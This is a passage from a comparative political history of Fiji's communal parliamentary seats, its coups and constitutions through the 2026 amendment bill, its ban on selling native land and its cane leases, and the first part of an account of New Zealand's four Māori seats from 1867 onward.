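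Bavadra's cabinet had seven indigenous and seven Indo-Fijian ministers. It could not change the entrenched laws without the chiefs' senators, and it lacked the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution. None of this reassured the Taukei Movement (*taukei* means the indigenous people, or owners of the land), which began organising marches and roadblocks. A meeting of two thousand people prepared a petition demanding a constitution under which indigenous Fijians "must always control the government to safeguard their special status and rights".

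### Two coups in one year

On 14 May 1987, a month after the government took office, masked soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka, third in command of the army, entered parliament and took the government prisoner. The new government had few means of resisting, because the unelected governor-general was a high chief and the soldiers were overwhelmingly indigenous. The army's ethnic make-up dated from colonial times. Cottrell and Ghai explain that many Indo-Fijians had been unwilling to fight for the empire on worse terms than Europeans, and that the authorities were reluctant to recruit them in the Second World War.

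The governor-general set up a committee to review the constitution. Most of its members proposed a single chamber with 28 elected indigenous deputies, eight nominees of the Great Council of Chiefs, 22 Indo-Fijians, eight general electors and one member from the island of Rotuma. The prime minister could have added up to four more. Without these additions, indigenous Fijians would have held 36 of 67 seats, or 54 percent, when they were 46 percent of the population. The proposal also required the prime minister to be indigenous.

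Bavadra's coalition rejected this. In September the governor-general brokered the Deuba Accord. The Alliance and the coalition would share an interim government equally while a foreign expert led a new review. Rabuka staged his second coup on 25 September, the day the accord was due to be announced, and then declared Fiji a republic. Bavadra had already lost office, so this coup prevented power-sharing rather than an Indo-Fijian government.

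### The 1990 constitution

By the end of the year Rabuka had handed the premiership back to Mara, who had lost the April election. Mara's unelected government decreed a new constitution in July 1990. It gave indigenous Fijians 37 of the 70 seats in the House, Indo-Fijians 27, general electors five and Rotuma one. All 70 seats were communal, so nobody could vote for a member of another community any more. Only an indigenous Fijian could be prime minister. The Great Council of Chiefs chose the president and 24 of the 34 senators.

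The distribution of the 37 seats also favoured rural indigenous Fijians over urban ones. Rural provinces received 32 seats and towns five, or 14 percent, although about a third of indigenous Fijians lived in towns. This reduced the influence of urban indigenous Fijians, who were more likely to vote for a party like Labour.

The quota guaranteed an indigenous majority in parliament, but that majority did not vote as a bloc. In the 1992 election, Rabuka led a new party sponsored by the chiefs. It won 30 of the 37 indigenous seats, and rivals won the other seven. Two indigenous candidates then competed to become prime minister, and Rabuka won with the support of Labour, the party he had overthrown five years earlier. In return he promised, among other things, to review the constitution.

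### The Reeves Commission and the 1997 compromise

In 1995 the government appointed a three-member commission led by Sir Paul Reeves, a former governor-general of New Zealand. The other members were Tomasi Vakatora, an indigenous politician, and Brij Lal, an Indo-Fijian historian. *The Commission's Recommendations*, an appendix to their 1996 report, made multi-ethnic government the main goal of the constitution and called for a gradual but decisive move away from communal representation. The commission wanted 45 of 70 seats to be open to candidates and voters of any race, and 25 to remain communal.

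Parliament almost reversed the proportions in the 1997 constitution, which had 25 open seats and 46 communal ones. Indigenous Fijians had 23 of the communal seats, Indo-Fijians 19, general electors three and Rotuma one. The constitution also allowed people of any ethnicity to become prime minister. Parliament passed it unanimously, with the approval of the Great Council of Chiefs.

Voters also ranked candidates in order of preference, a centripetal device meant to favour moderate parties that could attract second choices from other communities. This encouraged parties to form alliances before the election. But the constitution weakened that incentive by entitling every party with at least a tenth of the seats to a place in cabinet, whether or not it had joined an alliance. Reeves had not recommended this consociational rule.

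The table compares the seat shares set in 1970, 1990 and 1997 with the population when each took effect and later. For 1997, it covers only the 46 communal seats.

| Constitution | Census | Indigenous Fijian ratio | Indo-Fijian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970: 22 and 22 of 52 | 1966 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | 1986 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1990: 37 and 27 of 70 | 1986 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| | 2007 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 1997: 23 and 19 of 46 | 1996 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
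| | 2007 | 0.88 | 1.10 |

If the 1990 quota had lasted until 2007, it would still have guaranteed indigenous Fijians a majority, but with fewer seats than their share of the population would have given them. The men who set the quota were protecting their community against a population balance that was about to disappear.

### The 1999 election and the hostage crisis

Rabuka and the NFP leader, Jai Ram Reddy, fought the May 1999 election as partners and lost badly. Rabuka's party kept eight seats, and the NFP won none despite receiving about a third of the Indo-Fijian vote. Labour won 37 of the 71 seats with only about a third of first preferences. Most voters ticked a box that let their party rank the candidates for them, and several indigenous parties had ranked Labour ahead of Rabuka's party. The voting system rewarded alliances, but many of them were between parties that had only their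 dislike of the government in common.

Labour's leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. Most of his ministers were indigenous, and his government had far more indigenous support than Bavadra's because its indigenous allies had won a large share of their community's vote. Even so, on 19 May 2000 George Speight, a failed businessman, seized parliament with a group of armed men that included soldiers from a special unit Rabuka had created after the 1987 coups. They held Chaudhry and dozens of others for 56 days and demanded permanent indigenous control of government.

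The army commander, Frank Bainimarama, did not join them. He declared martial law, pushed aside Mara, who was by then president, and announced that the constitution was no longer in force. After negotiating the release of the hostages, he had Speight arrested. He then installed Laisenia Qarase, an indigenous banker, as prime minister instead of reinstating Chaudhry, so the coup still removed the elected government. In November, soldiers sympathetic to the rebels mutinied and tried to kill Bainimarama. Eight soldiers died in the mutiny.

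Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled in March 2001 that the 1997 constitution was still in force. The communal seats stayed in place, and Qarase won the 2001 and 2006 elections held under them.

### The army against an indigenous government

Qarase at first kept Labour out of the cabinet, despite the constitution's power-sharing rule. After the May 2006 election he appointed nine Labour ministers, which brought the system closer to what its designers had hoped for than at any time since 1997. Bainimarama overthrew him on 5 December 2006.

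The dispute was largely between indigenous leaders. Qarase had proposed a law that could have given amnesty to people involved in the 2000 coup, some of whom had links to the mutiny against Bainimarama. He had also tried to replace Bainimarama as commander. Bainimarama accused the government of corruption and racism and said he wanted to end politics based on race. In April 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled Bainimarama's government unlawful. The next day the president, who supported him, abrogated the 1997 constitution.

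In 2012 Bainimarama's government abolished the Great Council of Chiefs and appointed a constitutional commission under Yash Ghai, who co-wrote *Between Coups*. The government rejected the commission's draft and in September 2013 issued its own constitution by decree. Parliament became a single chamber of 50 members, elected from one national roll by open-list proportional representation, in which a vote for a candidate also counts for that candidate's party. Parties needed 5 percent of the vote to win a seat. The constitution included no communal seats and called all citizens Fijians, a name that had previously meant only the indigenous people.

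Bainimarama, an indigenous Fijian military commander, abolished the communal system by decree. Indigenous Fijians were by then well over half of the population and could expect to dominate an election without communal seats if they voted together. Bainimarama's party won the 2014 and 2018 elections with support from both indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians.

### Why did it happen?

The leaders of the 1987 and 2000 coups cited ethnic fear as the explanation. Both crises followed within about a year of an election that removed an indigenous-led party from power, and both attracted large crowds. The fear did not need to be well founded to have an effect. Cottrell and Ghai describe a "minority complex" among indigenous Fijians that persisted after they became the majority, and many worried about losing control of their land even though the chiefs' senators could block changes to the laws protecting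 it. But the violence was worse in 2000 than in 1987, even though the threat of being outnumbered was weaker. Fear also cannot explain the 2006 coup, in which the army removed a government that most indigenous voters had supported.

Rivalry among chiefs and regions, as well as ethnic fear, helps explain the coups. Bavadra came from the west, where many indigenous people felt that eastern chiefs had long neglected them, and the eastern establishment returned to office after the coup that removed him. In 2000 many of Speight's supporters came from Tailevu and Naitasiri, provinces near Suva, and their action led to the fall of Mara, the most powerful eastern chief. Some western chiefs responded by threatening to break away from the government in Suva. Indigenous Fijians were thus politically divided, but their chiefs could not have overthrown a government without soldiers.

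Class also helps to explain why Labour arose and who wanted it removed, though it is less useful for explaining the crowds. Labour threatened the people who had benefited from seventeen years of Alliance rule, and Cottrell and Ghai include disappointed office-seekers among those who refused to accept the 1987 result. Communal politics helped this elite by hiding what poor indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians had in common. Many indigenous landholders received little of the rent from their clan's land, and the poorest people in Fiji were Indo-Fijian. Still, most voters supported their own community's party, even when Labour asked them to vote as workers.

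The army's interests are clear after May 1987. They are harder to see in the coup that month, because Rabuka acted without his commander, who was abroad. The army then roughly doubled in size, and the 1990 constitution made it responsible for the country's well-being as well as its defence. The 2013 constitution gave it much the same role. Officers who took part in coups received immunity from prosecution. In 2006 the commander was defending his own position and, as he saw it, the army's authority against men who had tried to kill him.

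Ethnic fear probably best explains the choice of target in 1987 and 2000, and the army's own interests best explain the 2006 coup. The army decided the outcome of all four coups. Soldiers removed Bavadra's government in 1987, and Speight failed to keep power in 2000 because most soldiers refused to serve under him.

Fiji differs from a country whose quota has fallen too far behind its population. Indigenous Fijians were slightly under-represented in 1987, with a representation ratio of 0.92, but few of the protesters were asking for the two extra seats that would have corrected this. They wanted a guarantee that they would govern. The 1970 constitution had promised them seats and a veto, which was bound to conflict with that demand because other people could also choose the government. A secure place in opposition with a third of the seats would have been of little use to a group that expected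 to rule, and control of the army gave it an alternative that Turkish Cypriots and Lebanese Shia did not have in the same form.

### Changing the 2013 constitution

At the latest general election, in December 2022, Bainimarama's party won 26 of 55 seats. Rabuka's People's Alliance won 21, the NFP five and the Social Democratic Liberal Party (SODELPA), a mainly indigenous party, three. The last three formed a coalition, and parliament elected Rabuka prime minister by 28 votes to 27. Rabuka, who led the 1987 coups, returned to power under an electoral system without communal seats, in coalition with the NFP, which had been part of the government he overthrew. His government brought back the Great Council of Chiefs, now usually called the Bose Levu Vakaturaga.

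The government could not easily change the 2013 constitution. An amendment needed the support of three-quarters of all members of parliament and then three-quarters of all registered voters in a referendum. Turnout in the 2022 election was about 68 percent, and at that level a proposal would fail even if everyone who voted supported it. After a bill to loosen these rules failed in March 2025, the cabinet asked the Supreme Court for an opinion.

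The court replied on 29 August 2025 that the 2013 constitution was in force despite its military origins, but that its amendment thresholds were too high, according to International IDEA's *Supreme Court ruling lowers constitutional amendment standards* (2025). It lowered them to two-thirds of parliament and a simple majority of those voting in a referendum. The judges pointed to a "democratic deficit" in the constitution, as quoted in The Fiji Times' *Court creates pathway for amendments*. They refused the government's request to let parliament make changes without a referendum. They also left the immunity of the 1987 and 2000 coup-makers in place, as RNZ's *Fiji Supreme Court advises lowering requirements for amending 2013 Constitution* (2025) reported. Whereas the judges in Cyprus had let the government work around articles that nobody could amend, Fiji's judges made the amendment rules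 usable and kept the voters' consent as a condition.

A seven-member review commission began work in March 2026 and delivered a full draft constitution on 31 August. A month later the government introduced its own bill, which differs from that draft in many important ways, according to ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional Rewriting in Fiji*. Critics had already complained that the commission heard from only about 1 percent of Fijians and from few Indo-Fijians (Naimatau 2026, *Constitution review heard from 1% of Fijians, report reveals*).

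The bill would not restore communal seats in the House. Voters would elect 33 members from constituencies, and 22 list seats would bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Five constituencies would be maritime, covering outlying islands whose people are mostly indigenous or Rotuman. Four of these make up the Eastern Division, which had 36,274 people in the 2019–20 survey, or about 9,100 per constituency, compared with an average of about 28,500 in the other 29 constituencies. The Eastern Division would therefore have roughly three times as many constituency seats per person as the rest of the country, without any mention of race. The list seats would limit the effect on party totals.

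Indigenous representation would return mainly through a new Senate. *How the Constitution Bill would reshape Parliament* (Naimatau, 2026) reports that the president would appoint 14 of its 23 members on the advice of the Bose Levu Vakaturaga. That is 61 percent of the seats, very close to the iTaukei share of the population today, but the bill has no rule for updating the number. The Senate could reject an ordinary bill only once, but it would have much more power over constitutional amendments. According to Fiji Sun's *Constitution Review 2026* (2026), amendments would need two-thirds of each chamber, or three-quarters for entrenched provisions, and would not require a referendum. A two-thirds majority in the Senate is 16 votes, so any eight senators could block an amendment. Changes to the chiefs' own provisions would also need the approval of nine of the 14 senators appointed on the Bose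 Levu Vakaturaga's advice, according to *Bose Levu Vakaturaga role entrenched in Constitution Amendment Bill* (Rabonu, 2026).

Chiefs from Lau told the parliamentary committee that the Senate and the Bose Levu Vakaturaga must return and that the bill's safeguards for iTaukei land must not be weakened (Rabonu 2026, *Lau chiefs*). Premila Kumar, an opposition member, raised concerns about racial equality and minority rights. Deputy Prime Minister Manoa Kamikamica challenged her to name the citizens who would lose rights (Rabonu 2026, *Kamikamica*). Both may have a point, because the bill takes no vote away from Indo-Fijians but lets a body of indigenous chiefs choose most senators. It requires only that the prime minister's six nominees and the opposition leader's two reflect Fiji's diversity, including descendants of the indentured labourers.

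The bill passed its second reading on 2 October with 38 votes for, five against and nine abstentions. A two-thirds majority in the 55-member parliament requires 37 votes, so the government had one to spare. The NFP leader, Biman Prasad, said his party was voting to send the bill to committee and did not necessarily agree with all of it (Rabonu 2026, *Constitution Amendment Bill passes second reading*). By 1 November both the NFP and SODELPA had said they would not support the bill in its existing form (Naimatau 2026, *Constitution vote hangs in balance*).

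Parliament has added a sitting from 14 to 18 December to consider the bill, and approval would lead to Fiji's first national referendum (Naimatau, 2026, *Parl't approves extra week for Constitution Amendment Bill*). Rabuka said the bill will lapse if parliament rejects it (fijivillage, 2026, *Bill will die with current Parliament if rejected*). The next general election is due by 6 February 2027, and the new provisions would not take effect until 31 March 2028, so Fijians will elect the next parliament using a single national roll whatever happens to the bill.

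## Fiji: native land that cannot be sold

Fiji replaced its system of communal seats twice after independence, then abolished the seats in 2013. The ban on selling indigenous land predates the independence constitution by almost a century and is still in force. Indigenous Fijians owned about 83 percent of the country's land in 1970 and own about 90 percent today.

### How the land came to belong to clans

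Sir Arthur Gordon, who governed Fiji from 1875 to 1880, prohibited the sale of land held by custom, even between indigenous Fijians. European settlers and speculators were already claiming large parts of the fertile land. Brij Lal's *Islands of turmoil* (2006) attributes the policy to a belief that indigenous society would collapse without its land, as other Pacific societies had. Under the resulting division, settlers held about 10 percent of the land, the Crown 7 percent and indigenous owners 83 percent, according to Minority Rights Group's *Fiji Islands*.

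Most of the registered owners are *mataqali*, clans of several related families. Clan ownership was partly a colonial simplification. Padma Lal and Mahendra Reddy explain in *Old wine in a new bottle* (2003) that before British rule, individuals, families, clans and larger groups all owned land, and it often changed hands. Officials gradually fixed ownership at the clan level, so the guarantee froze each clan's land as well as the community's total. Land per member therefore falls as a clan grows and rises as it shrinks.

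The law made some allowance for this. The governor could give Crown land to a clan that had too little, and if a clan died out, its land passed to the Crown. The second rule helps explain the rise from 83 percent to about 90. By 2000 the state held land from clans that had died out and land that no clan had claimed when officials registered ownership. That August, the interim government that followed the year's coup decreed the transfer of both kinds to the board that manages native land. Lal, Lim-Applegate and Reddy calculate that this put more than 88 percent of the country under indigenous control. Other figures range from 87 percent to the 91 percent that Frank Bainimarama cited as prime minister.

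### One landlord for all native land

The *Native Land Trust Act* (1940) gave control of all native land to a board, now called the iTaukei Land Trust Board, which had to administer it for the owners' benefit. Clans could transfer land only to the Crown and could not mortgage it. The board could lease land if it was satisfied that the owners were not using it and were unlikely to need it during the lease. It could also set land aside as a reserve, which only indigenous Fijians could normally lease.

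The board gave the sugar company and Indo-Fijian growers a single landlord. But it could lease a clan's land outside the reserves without consulting the clan, so the owners had little say over who used their land, though their title was secure.

### Protection in four constitutions

Under the 1970 constitution, any three of the Great Council of Chiefs' eight senators could block a change to land law, even if the whole elected House supported it. The 1990 constitution required 18 of the chiefs' 24 nominees to approve such a change, and the same number to remove the veto itself. In *The Constitution as Supreme Law*, a chapter of its 1996 report, the Reeves Commission proposed giving the veto directly to the Great Council, which would approve changes by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

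Parliament left the veto with the chiefs' senators. The 1997 constitution listed customary land ownership among the principles of government, along with the rights of landlords and tenants under farm leases. It also entrenched the main tenancy law, so governments could not easily repeal the tenants' protection either.

The 2013 constitution abolished the Senate and with it the chiefs' veto, but moved the ban on sale into the bill of rights. Customary owners keep their land permanently, and only the state can acquire it from them. If the state takes land for a public purpose and later stops needing it, the land returns to its customary owners. Bainimarama argued that this closed a gap in the older ban, because indigenous land at Denarau and Momi had become freehold and then passed to private buyers, FBC News reported. According to Minority Rights Group, critics object that the new text does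 not affirm the indigenous right to free, prior and informed consent.

The chiefs' veto let a few senators stop a bill, whereas the new clause relies on the courts and on the rules for amending the constitution. Since 2025 those rules have required a referendum majority, and indigenous Fijians now make up most of the population. They can therefore defend the clause by voting, which they could not have been sure of doing in 1970.

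### Thirty-year leases

At the turn of the century, descendants of the Indian labourers made up 78 percent of Fiji's 23,420 cane growers, and 82 percent of cane land was leased native land. In the 1990s, Indo-Fijians leased about 107,000 hectares of native land for farming. This was only roughly 7 percent of all native land, but it often included a clan's best land.

A law from the 1960s gave tenants leases of at least ten years. In 1976, parliament amended the *Agricultural Landlord and Tenant Act* to set a minimum of 30 years for new leases and give most existing tenants a single extension of 20 years. For example, a ten-year lease that began in 1967 ran until 1977, and the extension carried it to 1997, after which the tenant had no right to renew.

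The Act capped annual rent at 6 percent of the land's unimproved value, which is what it would sell for without the tenant's buildings, drains and other improvements. Since nobody could sell native land, valuers had to estimate this value from freehold sales and existing leases. They were supposed to update the values every five years, but did not revise them between 1977 and 1987. The table shows the rents under the 1997 valuation, using figures from Lal and colleagues.

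| Class of land | Share of cane land | Official value per hectare | Yearly rent per hectare | Rent as share of crop's value | Rent as share of what the farmer had left after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1% | F$8,000 | F$480 | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| II | 7.5% | F$5,000 | F$300 | 8.1% | 23.5% |
| III | 20.1% | F$2,500 | F$150 | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| Marginal | 72.3% | F$900 | F$54 | 2.9% | 53.5% |

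Owners and tenants could both cite these numbers to support their complaints. Owners received about 3 percent of the crop's value on most cane land, while tenants on the same land gave up more than half of what they had left. Laisenia Qarase, the interim prime minister in 2000, complained that landowners got no direct share of the high prices the European Union paid for Fiji's sugar. Lal and Reddy reply that without those prices the land's official value, and so the rent, would have been lower.

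Tenants paid more than the official rent. About 86 percent of farmers reportedly gave landowners illegal "goodwill" payments, and the board later charged a fee of F$2,000 to F$22,000 for new leases. With these included, the yearly cost was 10 to 14 percent of the crop's value, compared with 10 percent for cane land in Queensland. The landlords' claim that rents were unusually low is correct for the legal rent but doubtful when these other payments are counted.

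### Who received the rent

The board could keep F$25 of every F$100 in rent for its costs. Chiefs at three levels received F$22.50, and the other members of the landowning group, who might number more than a thousand, divided the remaining F$52.50. Lal and Reddy found that a member's income from rent could range from F$2 to F$3,879. Even a tenfold rise in rent would have brought many owners little money.

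Some owners avoided the board by making informal agreements, known as *vakavanua*, with tenants. These were illegal, but in one tobacco district 72 percent of the growers surveyed used them, and rents were almost ten times the board's. The owners kept all the rent. Tenants gained quicker access to good land, including reserves, but had no legal security.

The board reduced its deduction to 15 percent in 2001. Bainimarama's government later abolished the chiefs' fixed portions, and since 2011 the board has divided rent equally among a group's members. With a 15 percent deduction, members would share F$85 of every F$100 in rent, but the number of members sharing it would be unchanged.

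### The leases expire

Between 1997 and 2001, 3,323 cane leases expired. The board reissued 883 of them, or 27 percent, to the sitting tenants as cane land, and gave another 174 tenants leases for house plots. It granted 1,132 new cane leases to other people, mostly indigenous Fijians. The rest of the land went back to its owners without a new cane lease.

Many clans said they wanted to farm the land themselves or were tired of low rents. Lal and colleagues consider the early refusals largely political. The government also offered F$10,000 to indigenous Fijians who took up cane farming, which was more than some landowners could expect in rent over a lifetime. Some reportedly took the money and never farmed. Mahendra Chaudhry's government offered evicted tenants F$28,000 each, but few received it. His promise of 30-year leases for Indo-Fijians angered many landowners in the months before the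 2000 coup.

The board wanted to move native land out of the 1976 Act and charge market rents. RNZ (2004) reported that 5,500 farm leases of all kinds had expired by May 2004. Indigenous owners had taken over more than 1,900 of the farms, and more than 1,880 were vacant and had reverted to bush. The board was losing rent and had recorded an operating loss, so it reversed its policy and encouraged former tenants to return.

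Renewal looks much more common in a later count. fijivillage's *Landowners Willing To Renew Leases* reported that 1,929 of the 2,252 leases that expired from 1997 to 2007 had been renewed or were in process. The total of 2,252 is smaller than the number of cane leases that had already expired by 2001, so it probably covers only cases that were still unsettled. fijivillage's *Renewal of Land Leases Discussed* reported that Bainimarama credited the renewals largely to a government incentive package and to owners recognising that they lacked the skills for productive cane farming. Many owners were evidently willing to lease again on better terms.

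By then many families had left. A cane lease usually included the family's house, so a farmer who lost the lease could lose both home and income. Few had savings, since cane income alone would have left about 90 percent of growers below the rural poverty line. Some moved to the towns and others emigrated.

Fiji produced more than 450,000 tonnes of sugar a year in the mid-1990s and less than 150,000 in 2010. The expiry of land leases was one cause, but the industry also lost favourable trade terms and failed to modernise. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects, and the industry would have lost some farmers anyway to the emigration that followed the coups.

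More than 1,000 further cane leases will expire by 2030, according to Fiji Sun's *Over 1,000 sugarcane leases to expire by 2030* (2026), and a parliamentary committee has urged the board to renew them in time. In 2026, the board responded to complaints from the northern cane districts by saying it had already renewed 440 of 602 leases due to expire between 2025 and 2035. Farmers there told fijivillage that about 40 leases had not been renewed. One said renewal usually costs around F$30,000 and that uncertainty about his lease made it hard to get a loan. The board has also turned some cane land over to housing and shops, which bring the owners more rent.

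### Why the ban outlasted the seats

The ban on selling native land has survived every change in the distribution of seats, but its legal safeguards have not. Coup governments removed the chiefs' veto when they abrogated constitutions in 1987 and 2009. Both times, the government ruled by decree and could have repealed the land laws without any senator's consent, but did not. Entrenchment therefore cannot be the main reason the ban survived.

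The political parties did not seriously dispute who should own the land. In the 1990s the mainly Indo-Fijian NFP argued for keeping the 1976 Act, which meant long leases rather than a right to buy. Bainimarama ended communal seats and abolished the Great Council of Chiefs, yet he strengthened the ban on selling native land. Horscroft's *The Politics of Ethnicity in the Fiji Islands* describes indigenous landownership as a symbol of the idea that indigenous interests come first. Any leader who needed indigenous votes or soldiers had good reason not to weaken the ban.

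Indigenous Fijians, who owned the land, also supplied nearly all of the army's soldiers. Cultural Survival's *Politics and Society in Post-Coup Fiji* called the army the ultimate guarantor of the indigenous establishment's power. Control of the army probably discouraged challenges to the ban on selling native land, but no government tested this by trying to repeal the ban. That control did not preserve the communal seats.

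Leasing helps explain why others tolerated the ban on selling native land, since one person can own a field while another earns a living from it. In a chamber of fixed size, one community can gain a seat only if another loses one, and the seats decide who governs everybody. An Indo-Fijian family with a secure lease could therefore accept indigenous ownership far more easily than permanent exclusion from government. The conflict became most severe when the leases ran out, which supports this explanation.

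Population change also worked in the guarantee's favour by narrowing the gap between indigenous Fijians' share of the land and their share of the population, even though they gained land. In 1966 they owned 83 percent of the land and made up 42 percent of the population, so their share of the land was about twice their share of the population. They now own about 90 percent of the land and make up 62 percent of the population, so it is about 1.5 times. Area is a crude measure, because much native land is unsuitable for farming.

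The best explanation for the survival of the ban on selling native land is that most people accept it and the land can still be leased. The army has also helped deter changes to it, though this matters less. But indigenous Fijians still felt politically insecure even though their land was protected, as the coups of 1987 and 2000 showed.

### What the ban has cost

Tenants bore much of the cost because they built homes and improved fields they could not keep. The Act entitled them to compensation for improvements the board had approved, but the board often refused to pay. A farmer near the end of a lease also has little reason to spend money protecting the soil.

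Clans cannot sell or mortgage their land, which makes it hard to raise capital from it to start a business. They also cannot legally bargain with a tenant without the board. Kurer argues in *Land tenure and sugar production in Fiji* that the board's powers keep owners and tenants from freely negotiating terms that would suit both. The economy loses when disagreements over those terms leave good farmland idle. To make leasing more attractive, Bainimarama's government created a second system, which allows leases of up to 99 years. Dodd calls it a new leasing regime in *The Land Use Unit*.

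Many of these costs come from the board and the lease rules, and Fiji could reduce them without allowing sales. Lal and colleagues suggest separating house plots from farm leases, so that a family could stop growing cane without losing its home, and setting rents according to what the land earns. If Fiji had allowed sales in the 1880s, clans could have permanently lost much of their best land, because the indigenous population was shrinking and settlers wanted that land. Land under a bad lease, by contrast, returns to its owners when the lease ends.

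## New Zealand, 1867 to 1993: four Māori seats whatever the population

Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, had four seats in parliament in 1868 and still had four in 1993. In between, their population fell to about 42,000 and then grew to more than 400,000. For most of this period Māori had fewer seats than their share of the population would have given them, whereas the fixed quotas in Lebanon and Cyprus gave Christians and Turkish Cypriots more.

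### A five-year measure

In 1840 about 540 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Its English text promised Māori the rights of British subjects, but the constitution of 1852 limited the vote to men with property above a set value, and few Māori qualified because they held nearly all their land in common. Only about 100 Māori voted in the first general election, in 1853, according to NZHistory's *Early elections*. In 1859 the Crown's lawyers in London confirmed that a share in communal land did not qualify anyone to vote. Most settlers welcomed this, because Māori votes could have outnumbered theirs in many North Island districts.

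In the 1860s the Crown fought several Māori tribes over land and authority, and some politicians thought that seats in parliament would help secure peace and reward the tribes that had sided with the Crown. Their 1862 motion for Māori representation lost by 20 votes to 17 (Joseph 2008, *The Maori Seats in Parliament*). An 1865 bill also failed. It would have valued communal land at five shillings an acre and given the vote to each man whose share was worth enough.

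A later attempt to create Māori seats succeeded in 1867, helped by rivalry between settlers in the two islands. Gold rushes had filled the South Island with miners, and parliament was about to give those on the west coast two new seats. Donald McLean, a North Island politician, proposed three Māori seats in the north and one in the south as "compensation", according to the *Maori Electoral Option Report* (1994) of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached the treaty. Northern politicians had wanted Māori to elect Pākehā, New Zealanders of European descent, to these seats. Te Ara's *Parliament established* explains that South Island members insisted on Māori representatives and opposed more than three Māori seats in the north because that would have upset the balance between the islands. The number four came from this regional bargain and had little to do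 with the size of the Māori population.

The Maori Representation Act 1867 gave the vote to all Māori men aged 21 or over, except those with convictions for treason or other serious crimes. Pākehā men without property did not get the vote for another 12 years. The Act was meant to last five years, by which time politicians expected Māori to own land individually and vote with everyone else. Converting land titles took much longer, so parliament extended the Act for five years in 1872 and indefinitely in 1876.

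Many Māori were unimpressed by the seats at first. *'A Proud Thing To Have Recorded'* (Moon, 2013) quotes a magistrate who met "great apathy" when he explained them, and another observer who wrote that Māori could not see how a member of one tribe could represent another.

### Too few seats, then enough, then too few

In 1867 about 50,000 Māori had four seats and about 250,000 Europeans had 72. That was one seat for every 12,500 Māori and one for every 3,500 Europeans. At the European rate, Māori would have had 14 seats. Estimates of both populations vary, and Network Waitangi's *Why are there separate parliamentary seats for Māori?* puts the proportional number at 20 and Moon at more than 20.

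The table shows the gap from 1867 to 1991. It uses the tribunal's estimates for 1867 and census figures from Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, for the other years. The last column gives the Māori representation ratio, where 1 is proportional.

| Year | Māori | Everyone else | Other seats | People per Māori seat | People per other seat | Māori ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 72 | 12,500 | 3,500 | 0.32 |
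| 1886 | 44,000 | 577,000 | 91 | 11,000 | 6,300 | 0.59 |
| 1891 | 44,000 | 624,000 | 70 | 11,000 | 8,900 | 0.82 |
| 1896 | 42,000 | 701,000 | 70 | 10,500 | 10,000 | 0.96 |
| 1921 | 57,000 | 1,215,000 | 76 | 14,300 | 16,000 | 1.12 |
| 1945 | 99,000 | 1,592,000 | 76 | 24,800 | 20,900 | 0.85 |
| 1966 | 201,000 | 2,475,000 | 76 | 50,300 | 32,600 | 0.67 |
| 1991 | 435,000 | 2,905,000 | 95 | 108,800 | 30,600 | 0.31 |

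The early figures are rough, because until 1926 district officials estimated the number of Māori instead of having them fill in census forms. The official definition of Māori also widened in the 1980s. A wider count in Figure.NZ's *Total Māori population in New Zealand* gives 249,000 Māori in 1966, which would lower that year's ratio from 0.67 to 0.54. The last row is calculated as if all Māori depended on the four seats, which was no longer true by 1991.

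*Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (Christoffel 2018) shows that for nearly fifty years Māori did not have fewer seats than their numbers warranted, although later writers have often said or implied that they always did. The earlier shortfall narrowed as the Māori population fell and the Pākehā population grew. Parliament removed much of what remained in 1887, when it voted to cut the number of European seats from 91 to 70 to save money during a depression.

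The premier, Harry Atkinson, had also wanted to cut the Māori seats by a quarter, by merging the South Island's only Māori seat into a northern one. Its member, Tame Parata, objected that his constituents would lose their advocate after the many injustices they had suffered from the government. James Carroll, another Māori member, pointed out that Māori were already short of seats. Atkinson gave way, and the House voted by a majority of 19 to keep all four seats. Opponents accused the Māori members of trading their votes for the seats, which the members denied. By Christoffel's figures, a Māori seat represented 58 percent more people than a European one in 1887 and 17 percent more in 1890.

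The Māori population began to recover after 1896, but the Pākehā population was also growing. The number of European seats stayed at 76 from 1902 to 1969, and from 1908 to 1931 Māori had slightly more seats per person than Pākehā. Māori numbers then rose quickly. By 1966 half of all Māori were under 15, according to Stats NZ's *New Zealand Official Yearbook 1972* (1972), so the shortage of Māori seats was certain to get worse.

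### Why the number stayed at four

Māori repeatedly asked for seats in proportion to their population. In 1876 a petition with 395 signatories asked parliament to make the Māori seats permanent and match their number to the population. Parliament made them permanent but kept the number at four. Tāwhiao, the leader of a movement that had united many tribes under a Māori king, took the same request to Britain in 1884. The next year the minister for Māori affairs, John Ballance, promised to propose seats in proportion to population. The premier supported him, but by 1886 Ballance was telling Māori that parliament would not add any. The country was in debt, and many politicians wanted a smaller House.

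In 1887 parliament created an independent commission to redraw the European electorates after each census, but gave it no power over the Māori ones. At first the commission could not add European seats either, but from 1965 the law let it add them in the North Island as the population grew. Eruera Tirikatene, the member for Southern Maori, asked unsuccessfully for a fifth Māori seat and the same rule for Māori. European seats, which officials later renamed general seats, rose from 76 to 95 by 1993.

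Party interests also help to explain the delay. Labour held all four Māori seats from 1943 to 1993, as Taonui notes in *Ngā māngai*, so its conservative rival, the National Party, could expect any new Māori seat to go to Labour. Labour could count on Māori votes and did not need to offer much for them. It governed from 1935 to 1949 and again from 1957 to 1960 without adding a Māori seat, even though a Māori Labour conference had asked for six in 1936.

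Most of the politicians who wanted to abolish the seats were Pākehā, and they were often in opposition to a government that Māori members supported. In 1902 they opposed the Liberal Party, which had governed with the help of Māori members since 1891. National called for abolition in the 1950s, after Labour's long period in office, but never seriously tried to abolish the seats because Māori opinion was solidly against it. Some of the arguments for abolition had merit. Frederick Pirani said in 1902 that the seats kept Pākehā members from taking an interest in Māori affairs, since no Māori could vote them out. Carroll, unusually for a Māori member, agreed that Māori would do better on a common roll. Te Ara's *Controversy over Māori seats* quotes Wī Pere's reply that Māori were "recognised as a distinct people" only through the seats.

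### Separate and worse rules

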